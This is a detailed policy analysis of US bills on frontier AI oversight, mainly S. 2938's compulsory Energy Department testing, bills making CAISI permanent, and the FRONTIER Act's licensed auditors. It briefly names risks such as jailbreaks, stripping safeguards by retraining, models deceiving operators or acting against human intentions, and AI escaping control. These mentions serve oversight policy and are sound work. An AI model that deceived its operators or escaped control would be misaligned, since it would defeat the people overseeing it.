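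The programme's red teams would need expertise "comparable to sophisticated malicious actors", and their methods would have to match or exceed expected jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its safeguards). Where feasible, the programme would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind" evaluations, a term the bill does not explain. It would give each developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures evaluated, and would recommend ways to contain or reduce the risks.

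Blumenthal said the programme would give the public "the information necessary to benefit from AI promises". The bill requires reports to developers and to Congress but none to the public, and much of the testing would be classified. The public might learn something from the reports to Congress, but could easily learn less than it did from CAISI before publication stopped.

### What developers would have to hand over

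A developer would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary any materials "necessary to carry out the program". The bill lists the system's code, training data and model weights, its "interface engine or other implementation", and detailed information about its training and architecture.

This could be much more than CAISI gets from a company that lends it a model. If the department held the weights, its scientists could run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards through further training and keep testing for as long as they liked. A developer that provides only remote access can watch the testing and end access when it chooses.

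S. 2938 would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for staying out of the programme, withholding materials or deploying a model without complying. The Romney bill made that amount the maximum, but it also included a prison term, which S. 2938 does not.

According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the fine is high enough to "bite even the sector's largest companies". That may not be true for a company that expects to earn billions by releasing a model early. The bill does not specify who would impose the fine or how a developer could contest it.

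### Taking part or passing

Accounts of the bill differed on what a developer would have to do before releasing a model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would prohibit deployment until a model "meets the bill's required safety criteria", and described the fine as a penalty for operating without "government clearance". Biometric Update wrote of "pre-market approvals". Dean Ball's phrase about a federal "veto point", quoted earlier on licensing, implies a similar reading. Senator Hawley's office, however, said only that developers would have to submit information about their products before deploying them.

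The wording of section 4 supports Hawley's office. Nobody may deploy an advanced system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires developers only to participate in the programme and provide materials on request. The bill contains no safety criteria, no pass mark and no procedure for granting or refusing clearance. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had performed very badly on every test.

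A developer would not have to wait for test results before releasing a system. The programme must "offer" testing, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and no waiting period. FedScoop wrote that systems would be "sidelined" until the developer showed that its product complied with the programme. That is closer to the bill's text than Nextgov's version, but it still suggests that officials would judge the product.

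The department could nevertheless delay a release in practice. If it asked for a complete copy of a model's training data, the developer would be out of compliance until it handed the data over, and assembling them might take months. The developer could refuse on the grounds that the data were not "necessary" to the programme, but it would risk a penalty of at least $1 million for each day it withheld them.

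The bill also does not define "participate". The Secretary could plausibly argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are over. It would be much harder to argue that participation includes making the changes the testers propose, because the bill calls their containment protocols "recommended".

A smaller problem is that the bill does not delay developers' duties, even though the programme might not exist for the first 90 days. A strict official could say that nobody was participating yet and that all new releases therefore had to stop. The sponsors surely did not intend this, and adding one sentence to the bill would fix it.

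### The four powers

S. 2938 clearly grants the power to require a test. Government scientists could test a model themselves and demand the access they need, whereas the Romney bill would have had the company run the government's test on its own model. S. 2938 does not guarantee that the scientists would finish, or even start, testing before the model was released.

The bill never mentions developers' safety frameworks. The Secretary could perhaps request an existing framework as background to the tests, and the testers could criticize it in their report. But a developer without a framework would not have to write one, and nobody would have to decide whether a framework was good enough.

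The power to judge compliance covers only the bill's own two duties, so the managers in the earlier example would not violate S. 2938 by cutting short the outside testing they had promised. Breaking that promise might matter less, though, if the department's own red team had spent a month testing the model.

The department could stop a release only if the developer failed to cooperate. If its scientists found that a model gave an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, they would include this in their report to the company and could tell Congress. The company could still release the model the next day, although officials elsewhere might try to use other laws, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in 2026. Under the Romney bill, an official could have forbidden the release because of the finding itself.

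So the bill has a severe penalty for withholding information about a model but none for releasing a model that everybody involved knows to be dangerous. That design makes more sense for a research programme than for a permanent safety law, and the bill is framed as research. Its stated purpose is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to regulate AI later.

### The plan for permanent oversight

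The Secretary would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight of advanced AI. If the programme took the full 90 days allowed to start, the plan would draw on at most nine months of testing. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The plan would have to summarize the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements". It would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight might need. The bill says regulation should follow from evidence, but the Secretary would have to recommend licensing requirements that fit the test results whether or not those results showed that licensing was a good idea.

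Part of the programme's work would concern artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can work on its own for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. The programme would assess how close tested systems might come to it and develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Biometric Update called the nationalization clause perhaps the bill's most controversial. The clause does not give anyone the power to nationalize, but companies would be sending their weights to a department that was also studying whether the government should take them over.

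### Why the Energy Department

The sponsors did not explain in their announcement why they chose the Energy Department. The reason may be that the bill emphasizes classified testing and the department has worked with nuclear secrets for decades. Romney and his colleagues had listed the department as a possible home for their licensing office on similar grounds.

The fullest case for testing at the Energy Department appears in another bill, S. 4664, which Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced on 10 July 2024. The reported version, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), finds that the department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The department has led the design and operation of the country's foremost supercomputers. One of its agencies, the National Nuclear Security Administration,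 maintains the nuclear stockpile and has the world's best data on strategic weapons. Biden's order had also told the Energy Secretary to lead work on AI testbeds.

Manchin had made a similar argument at a Senate hearing in 2023, saying that federal agencies with an AI problem "look to the DOE and its labs for help" (Rev, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*). His example was a laboratory that used AI to find abandoned oil and gas wells, which is useful work but very different from determining whether a chatbot is lying.

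The argument for testing at the Energy Department is strongest for nuclear weapons, and fairly strong for other threats that require classified facilities or a lot of computing power to test for. It is weak for civil liberties and labour markets, where the department has no obvious advantage over anyone else.

S. 4664 would have created a programme at the department to evaluate and reduce AI risks. The risks it listed included help with nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and the ability of AI to deceive a human operator or act on its own against human intentions. Senators had therefore wanted the department to study scheming before Hawley and Blumenthal proposed it. But S. 4664 would have imposed no testing duties on developers, relying instead on partnerships between the department and private companies.

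As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (S. 4664) would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, most of it for purposes other than risk evaluation. At least eight AI research centres would each have received $30 million or more a year. The version that left committee on 21 November 2024 dropped that authorization from the section, and the bill expired with the 118th Congress six weeks later. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (S. 2938) makes testing mandatory, which S. 4664 did not, but it provides no money.

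One of the best arguments against choosing the department came from inside its own laboratories. In August 2023, *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) reported on a talk by Rick Stevens, a senior scientist at Argonne National Laboratory. Stevens wanted Congress to give the department a leading role in AI research, but said it was "probably not the right organization to be the lead on monitoring and regulation". His view is telling because he was lobbying for a bigger role for the department at the time. S. 2938 partly respects his distinction, because the department would test models and draft a plan for regulation but leave regulation itself to a later law.

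The department also has a stake in AI's success. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that in November 2025, two months after the bill's introduction, Trump put the department in charge of a national effort to speed up discovery with AI. A department that needs AI companies' help with its largest science project may be slow to tell Congress that their products are dangerous. CAISI has a similar problem because it is the industry's main contact in government.

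### What remains for CAISI

S. 2938 does not mention CAISI or NIST. It would neither abolish the institute nor give it a legal basis, and it would not require the Energy Secretary to consult anyone at Commerce. In 2024, by contrast, S. 4664 would have required the Energy Secretary to consult five officials on AI risks, including the Secretary of Commerce, and the Future of AI Innovation Act would have had NIST and the Energy Department run testbeds together.

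CAISI could keep its voluntary agreements and would still be a natural place to test models below the threshold. The Energy Department might also ask it for help. But a company that had given its weights to one federal department under threat of a fine would have little reason to share the same model with another voluntarily. CAISI would probably lose its most important work unless the two departments agreed to share it.

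### Objections

The bill authorizes no new money, as Coyle (2025) noted in *S 2938 Introduced*, a review of the text. The Energy Department already has the computers and many of the people it would need, and the Secretary could ask for more in the plan for Congress. But those people have other jobs, and skilled red teams are expensive.

Under S. 2938, developers could release their models while the department worked through its queue, so a shortage of staff would mostly mean that nobody had examined the models in time. If developers needed the department's approval, slow testing would delay their releases, and they would lobby Congress to fund more testers.

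Coyle's more fundamental objection was that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme", although he accepted that the bill would not let the department oversee developers as a regulator does. He also argued that the scheme was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". He is right that it is regulation in practice, because a company facing a daily fine would probably treat it as such even if the government called the programme research. But his prediction is too confident. The bill would not let the department make its recommended licensing rules binding, so Congress would have to pass another law, and it has struggled to pass laws about AI.

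The most serious objection may be that a government collection of several companies' model weights would be an obvious target for spies. The department's experience with nuclear secrets is reassuring, but the findings in S. 4664 state that the national laboratories gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their premises, information or technology in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, and that adversaries increasingly target the department's research.

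Most of those visitors presumably never went near a classified system. S. 2938 would not require the Secretary to collect weights, so officials could test a model on the developer's own computers if that seemed safer. But the bill currently sets no standard of protection, and it should require one, as the Romney bill did for developers.

Coyle also complained that the bill would not stop the department from sharing companies' information, either on its own initiative or in response to a public-records request. The worry about records requests is somewhat overstated, because trade secrets already have protection. The freedom to share is partly an advantage, because staff could warn other agencies of a danger. The confidentiality clause in the Future of AI Innovation Act might have prevented such warnings.

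Biometric Update, like MIRI before it, warned that better algorithms might let some dangerous systems escape the fixed compute threshold. It expected the Secretary's right to propose a new definition to help keep the figure current, but that is doubtful because any change would require a new law. Congress does have reason not to let an official widen the reach of a law with fines this large. As a compromise, the bill could let the Secretary lower the threshold within set limits.

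Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in Biometric Update, says of such laws that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough". He wants developers to report harmful events after release as well. S. 2938 defines an adverse AI incident but uses the definition only to decide what to test for. A developer whose model caused such an incident would have to tell the department only if asked.

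### Status and reuse

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, on the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's status page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, showed no further action as of 22 June 2026, and there is no sign of a committee hearing. Only one of the committee's 28 members had signed on, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who joined in March 2026 and has also written her own AI draft. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her support might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, but that industry opposition could still stop it.

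The sponsors tried again in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the dangers of the companies' products. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote. They cited recent hacks of public websites by swarms of AI agents and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election.

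Senate leaders were interested in compulsory testing by then, but through the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce send government auditors to test companies' products. Cruz's committee oversees Commerce, which may have made that choice more attractive to him. Those talks had also stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

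The next day, at a subcommittee hearing described in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley outlined another bill, which would make companies liable for harm done by AI agents they had designed recklessly. This would fill a gap in S. 2938, which has no penalty for a developer that takes part in the tests but releases the model despite an alarming report.

No House member appears to have introduced a companion bill with the same text. The closest House bill is the ATOMIC Act, which Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, it would create a seven-year programme at the Energy Department that has almost the same name as the one in S. 2938 but covers only nuclear risks. The largest developers would have to provide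 secure access and technical information.

The ATOMIC Act addresses some objections to the Senate bill. It protects trade secrets, and it replaces the compute threshold with a financial one, covering companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Better algorithms won't make that threshold outdated, though it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. The bill also keeps to the subject on which the Energy Department's expertise is hardest to dispute, so its tests would not be aimed at biological weapons or cyberattacks.

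S. 2938 will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will have 56 seats in the next Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. If Blumenthal reintroduces the bill, he will still need votes from Republicans like Hawley.

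## The 2026 bills to make CAISI permanent as a voluntary tester

In 2026, the members who had tried to codify the institute in 2024 proposed two bills that would write CAISI into law without requiring companies to work with it. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced a new Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) on 26 February, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) on 18 June. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, by contrast, would make companies take part in tests but gives CAISI no role.

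This time the White House supported codification, at least in principle. Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, told a House hearing in January that codifying CAISI was an "important part of the larger AI agenda", according to MeriTalk.

### Standards or evaluations

Kratsios and Obernolte agreed that CAISI needed a statute but had different ideas of its job. Kratsios wanted it to "focus on what NIST is really good at", meaning standards. He argued that good standards would help AI spread through many industries. Obernolte emphasized CAISI's model evaluations, which he called "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". A sectoral regulator oversees one industry, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medical devices. If a company wanted to sell a medical device containing a language model, the FDA could use CAISI's tests and would need fewer AI specialists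 of its own.

Writing standards and evaluating models overlap, since people who have never tested a model are unlikely to write a good standard for testing one, but the two jobs need different resources. A standards office can work with a modest budget, while an evaluator needs computing power, staff who are good at finding models' weaknesses, and access to models before release. Kratsios's preference also fits the executive order of June 2026, which gave the NSA the main role in testing. The Senate bill is closer to his view, and the House bill is closer to Obernolte's.

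### What changed in the Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) keeps most of what the Senate Commerce Committee approved in 2024. Young's office said in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) that the new version reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding of CAISI".

| Subject | Reported, December 2024 | Introduced, February 2026 |
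|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | "Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation" |
| Mission | To help develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems" | The same, but the practices may also feed into the work of "standards development organizations" |
| Aim of the practices | "reliable and secure development" | "secure development, deployment, and use" |
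| Listed tasks | Seven | The same seven and ten more |
| Basis for assessments | "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" | The same |
| Enforcement | No authority "that was not in effect on the day before" enactment | The same |
| Money for the institute | No amount | No amount |
| Private donations | A new foundation could raise them for NIST | No foundation |
| Cruz's ban on 13 ideas about race, sex and AI | Included | Omitted |

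The new name is already out of date. Commerce has since renamed the institute again, so the bill would change the name back.

Some of the ten new tasks would be useful. CAISI would help federal agencies run their own evaluations, examine ways to protect AI systems from cyberattacks, and provide a toolkit for responding to attacks that involve AI. It would also examine safeguards against "unintended use" of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. "Unintended" presumably means not intended by the developer, so it would include deliberate misuse. Examining safeguards could also mean reading about them instead of testing a model, which would be much harder.

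Other tasks have little to do with testing. CAISI would work with the Secretary of Labor on a list of "high-priority occupations" for AI training, look for weaknesses in the supply of computer chips, and examine how the government could use AI against fraud. The bill authorizes no money for any of this. A director with a small staff could comply with the law while spending most of the year on these tasks.

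The section on the institute no longer uses the word "safety". The word still appears elsewhere in the bill, for example in a list of possible topics for prize competitions.

Several weaknesses of the 2024 text remain, although the sponsors had more than a year to fix them. The confidentiality clause has no exception for emergencies, and the confidentiality clause for the testbeds excludes the Energy Department. One provision mentions a director of the center, but none creates the post. A clause on public datasets cites Biden's revoked executive order.

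Dropping Cruz's ban on "woke" AI guidance is probably the biggest improvement for the institute, because its voluntary guidance could then cover bias. Cruz had aimed the ban at policies he expected from Democrats, and Republicans may have seen less need for it with Trump in office.

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a co-sponsor of the 2024 bill, drafted a much larger AI proposal, nearly 300 pages long, that would also write CAISI into law. She joined Hawley and Blumenthal's bill that month too, so she evidently saw no conflict between a voluntary tester at Commerce and a compulsory programme at the Energy Department.

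### The House bill: a Center for AI Security and Innovation

The 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The center would keep the abbreviation CAISI, but "security" would replace "standards" in its name. The U.S. House of Representatives lists four co-sponsors for the bill as introduced: the Democrat Valerie Foushee and three Republicans, including Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee.

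Obernolte's 2024 bill let the proposed center choose whether to evaluate models. The new one makes evaluation a duty. Among other things, the director would have to:

- set up a process for voluntary agreements under which the center and companies would test frontier systems for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in classified settings if necessary
- evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries
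- evaluate and improve defences against model theft, tampering and jailbreaks
- support NIST's laboratories in developing voluntary standards, and assess whether companies adopt them
- compare what American and foreign systems can do

CAISI already does much of this because the Commerce Department has chosen to. The bill would require CAISI to run evaluations even if its director preferred desk studies, but it sets no minimum number and does not require them before a model is released.

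The center would have 180 days to publish a capability-based definition of a "covered frontier system". Until then, nobody could be sure which systems it had to evaluate. The director could update the definition without a new law, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed compute threshold. Developers could also read it, unlike the classified benchmarks under Trump's June order. But the government might end up with two definitions, one from CAISI and one from the NSA, and a model could meet only one of them.

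The bill would require the Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, to appoint a qualified director within three months. It does not protect the director from removal, so the White House could have pushed out Collin Burns just as easily under this law as it did that spring.

The other provision would give the director a place in "any interagency process" on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. It would have given Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, a good argument for joining officials' discussions of Mythos. It would help less when the president decides by phoning a few advisers and business leaders, because those calls are probably not an interagency process.

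### Companies' data and the center's findings

H.R. 9363 keeps a rule from Obernolte's first bill against regulating a company on the basis of information it volunteers. Tsalidis and Klein had called that rule "highly risky" in the first bill. The volunteered information would also be exempt from public-records requests, and nobody could publish it without the company's consent.

The consent rule could conflict with the clause that lets the director publish evaluations. A developer that lends the center an unreleased model could argue that the test results contain information it provided, so publishing them requires its approval. This problem would not arise with a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI's recent practice of publishing evaluations of Chinese models but not American ones could therefore continue under the law, even if a future White House wanted more openness.

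The rule on regulation also undermines Obernolte's own argument for evaluations. A medical regulator could copy the center's test methods, but it might be unable to act on the center's findings about the particular model the regulator was reviewing. Those findings would often be more useful than the methods, and the regulator might have to repeat the work to get findings it could act on.

The center could still warn other agencies of a danger, as it could under the 2024 House bill, and its stated activities include helping companies and agencies exchange information about risks. The bill also does not change existing reporting duties, so a state that already required developers to report how they tested their models could still demand those records.

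A clause titled "Prohibition on regulations" denies the center power over companies by withholding "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority" from its director. Despite the title, the clause does not ban regulating AI. Further clauses repeat that the bill gives no new enforcement powers to the Secretary or the head of NIST and no regulatory authority to any agency.

### A five-year center

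The House bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress appropriated for CAISI in fiscal 2026. But all its provisions on the center would expire five years after enactment, before the authorization ran out.

At the January hearing, Obernolte said the government needed a body with a "long-term mission". With a five-year limit, a law signed in December 2026 would keep the center in place through the change of president in January 2029, the kind of moment that worried him, but Congress would have to renew it by December 2031. Such a limit makes sense for an experiment, but CAISI had already been running for more than two years. The Senate bill sets no end date for the institute, though its testbeds would close after seven years.

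### The four powers

Neither bill grants any of the four powers. The Senate bill repeats the 2024 language on enforcement and disclosure, so CAISI would have the same legal position towards companies as under S. 4178.

The House bill gives the center some firmer duties. It would require the director to evaluate American frontier systems but would not require developers to provide them. If a company refused, the center could test the model after its public release, but only with its safeguards on, which would reveal much less.

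Neither bill would require developers to write a safety framework. The House bill would require the center to assess whether developers were adopting its voluntary standards, and published frameworks would be an obvious source of evidence. The center could point out what a framework lacked but could not demand a better one.

That duty also slightly affects compliance. If NIST's standards recommended two weeks of outside testing before release, the center's staff would have a statutory reason to ask the developer in the earlier example how long its testing had lasted. The developer could decline to answer. If it admitted to four days, the center could not publish that without the developer's consent.

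The center also could not delay a release. If it found that a model helped an untrained person make a biological weapon, the director could report the finding directly to the National Security Council, which is an improvement on waiting to be asked. If officials there then tried to use export controls, the developer could invoke the rule on volunteered information.

### The markup of 25 June 2026

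The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve H.R. 9363, one of ten AI bills it approved that day. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had objected in 2024 when Obernolte's bill changed the institute's name. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), she called the new bill "critical legislation" and raised no such objection.

The House Science Committee's record describes Obernolte's substitute text as making "conforming and technical changes". The June draft needed some of these because it assigned work to an Under Secretary of Commerce "for Standards and Innovation", although the head of NIST is the Under Secretary for Standards and Technology, and it used the center's old name in one place.

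Three amendments to the substitute passed by voice vote:

- Bill Foster's, on standards for AI agents
- Foushee's, which added research on explaining how models reach their outputs
- George Whitesides's, which told the center to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, where AI systems do the work of AI researchers

Foster's and Whitesides's amendments bring the bill closer to covering the dangers that MIRI had wanted the Romney bill to cover, but only as subjects for standards and study. Foushee withdrew an amendment that would have added child safety assessments.

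The main disagreement was about money, and it did not follow party lines. According to Roll Call, Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, which would have put CAISI's budget slightly above UK AISI's. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said perhaps even the proposed increases were too small. Less than two years earlier, his Republican predecessor had defended $10 million and warned against a blank check.

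Obernolte nevertheless withdrew the amendment. He said nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed, but that this would be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor. Babin's reason was more political. He said the committee should avoid a figure that would "undermine future progress on the bill", presumably thinking of Republicans outside the committee. Lofgren withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans", probably meaning the money CAISI had borrowed from the Technology Modernization Fund.

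Obernolte also offered, then withdrew, an amendment to lift the limit on "critical technical experts". The June draft would let the Secretary hire up to 15 of them at special pay rates. But the limit applies to everyone appointed under "this subsection", which also covers the center's ordinary staff. Read literally, it would cap the whole center at 15 people. Nobody seems to have intended that, but a budget official might use the literal reading to save money.

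The day's sharpest exchange was about a separate bill on data centres. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull that bill if she offered an amendment on how data centres affect nearby communities. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would take up every amendment.

### Eleven bills from one draft

H.R. 9363 is part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft covered subjects including research funding, school curricula and safety rules for the largest models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject.

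Saxena also writes that 11 bills cleared the Science Committee in July. The committee's record lists ten, all cleared on 25 June, and some were older than the draft.

The split made sense for CAISI because its bill went to a committee that had approved a similar one in 2024. The bill also no longer had to wait for agreement on the draft's most disputed provision, a three-year preemption of state laws on how developers build AI models. The provisions on safety rules and private auditors went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act.

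But Obernolte said in September that the pieces could be combined again for a floor vote in December. That would help the parts that are harder to pass by attaching them to popular ones. It would be bad for CAISI, because a bill with no recorded opposition in committee would again depend on a deal over state laws.

### No floor vote by early December

None of the Science Committee's bills from the package had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said that day. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee vote as the latest action on H.R. 9363.

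On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), reported that Obernolte said House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress began on 3 January. According to the newspaper, the bill would fund CAISI at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The amendment Obernolte withdrew in June had the same annual amount, so either he had settled on that figure or the newspaper was describing the larger package.

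The annual defence bill was the other possible route, but the AI proposals for it that Lau and colleagues described on 1 December all concerned exports of advanced chips. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also identified chip exports as the AI subject Congress might act on before the end of the year. By early December there was no sign that negotiators had put CAISI into the defence bill or a year-end package, though they could still add it.

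In December 2024, Republicans were about to take control of Congress and could wait for better terms. Now Democrats were in that position, and Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in ways that Obernolte had not accepted. Both developments made a combined bill less likely, but H.R. 9363 could still pass on its own if House leaders made time for it.

No Senate committee appears to have voted on S. 3952, which differs from the House bill on the center's name, funding, tasks and expiry date. Both chambers would have to pass the same text before 3 January 2027, when both bills lapse.

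## The FRONTIER Act: licensed auditors and an emergency power for Commerce

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that contained Obernolte's plan to make CAISI permanent, also included rules for the largest developers. Title I would require them to write and follow safety frameworks and hire auditors licensed by CAISI. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of those rules as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It keeps the licensed auditors and lets the Secretary of Commerce shut down a dangerous model, but it gives CAISI no role.

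An earlier bill, Senator John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act of 2024, proposed that NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside audits of AI. It would not have required companies to hire auditors, so it would mostly have helped auditors agree on how to conduct audits.

### CAISI as a licensing office

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish CAISI by law. It would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, ten times CAISI's 2026 appropriation, and let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers. Most of CAISI's work would stay voluntary. The main exception would be licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and the law.

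The audits would apply to "large frontier developers". In the draft, these are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates. Each would have to publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally.

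The draft addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The harm must result from the model providing help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. MIRI had wanted the Romney bill to address the last of these dangers.

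### How an audit would run

Under the June draft, an audit would go as follows:

1. The developer hires an IVO with a CAISI licence. It must do so within a year of the law's enactment and every six months after that.
2. The IVO asks for unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. The developer must provide whatever is "reasonably necessary". It may impose security rules to protect its secrets, but the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in its report.
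3. The IVO judges whether the developer has kept to its framework and the law, and whether the framework is good enough.
4. The IVO sends its report to CAISI, with any changes it recommends. State attorneys general can sign up to receive copies.
5. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer tells CAISI what it has done or will do in response. It must include the IVO's signed opinion on whether that is enough.
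6. If the developer has broken the rules, the IVO or CAISI can refer the case to the US Attorney General. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has signed up, can sue for up to $1 million per violation per day and ask a court to order compliance.

CAISI could discipline the auditor but could not fine the developer. The draft requires the developer to respond to the IVO's recommendations but not to adopt them, so no law enforcement official could punish a developer merely for rejecting them.

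Judging whether a framework is good enough would be much harder than checking whether a company followed it. The draft's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If an auditor thinks a model has a one in a thousand chance of helping somebody kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is ten deaths, and a model that speeds up medical research might easily save more lives than that. The auditor could therefore approve a risk that most people would find appalling, and two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions because they estimated the benefits differently.

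Like Obernolte's other bills, the draft would also bar any government from using information a company gave CAISI for its work to regulate that company. This could undermine the draft's own audits. Running the audit system is part of CAISI's work, so a developer could argue that prosecutors may not use its response to an audit against it. The sponsors surely did not intend this, and the FRONTIER Act does not contain the rule.

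The draft's rules on frameworks and audits would expire three years after enactment. The first audits would not be due for a year, so audits would run for about two years unless Congress renewed the rules.

### What moved from CAISI to Commerce officials

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention CAISI. It gives the draft's regulatory duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the new emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce.

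| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for safety frameworks | Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with CAISI | Under Secretary |
| Licensing and disciplining IVOs | CAISI | Under Secretary |
| Receiving IVO reports | CAISI | Under Secretary, with a redacted version for the public |
| Receiving incident reports | CAISI | Under Secretary |
| Suspending a model | No official | Secretary |
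| Money | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | No authorized amount, and fees only to cover the cost of registering developers |
| Expiry | Three years | None |

The sponsors most likely dropped CAISI because they had split the draft among committees, and CAISI and the rules for developers went to different ones. This division also fits H.R. 9363, which only codifies CAISI, because that bill would deny CAISI's director any regulatory authority. If both bills passed, CAISI would test models with companies' permission, and another office would regulate the companies.

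This arrangement has some merit, because companies may share more with testers who do not also write the rules. But CAISI has the government's most experienced model testers outside the intelligence agencies, and the new Under Secretary would start with no staff and no authorized funding. The bill would let the Under Secretary ask CAISI for help but would not require this.

The two bills could also conflict. If a voluntary CAISI test showed that a model was extremely dangerous, the developer could argue that H.R. 9363's rule on volunteered information bars the Secretary from basing an emergency order on that finding. Congress should settle this before passing both bills.

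The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary. The bill does not provide for Senate confirmation or protection from removal, so the post would be no more secure than CAISI's directorship has been.

### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act replaces the June draft's revenue test with tiers that also depend on how much a company spends on AI. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The financial figures cover a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

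| Tier | Threshold | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use; register with Commerce |
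| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

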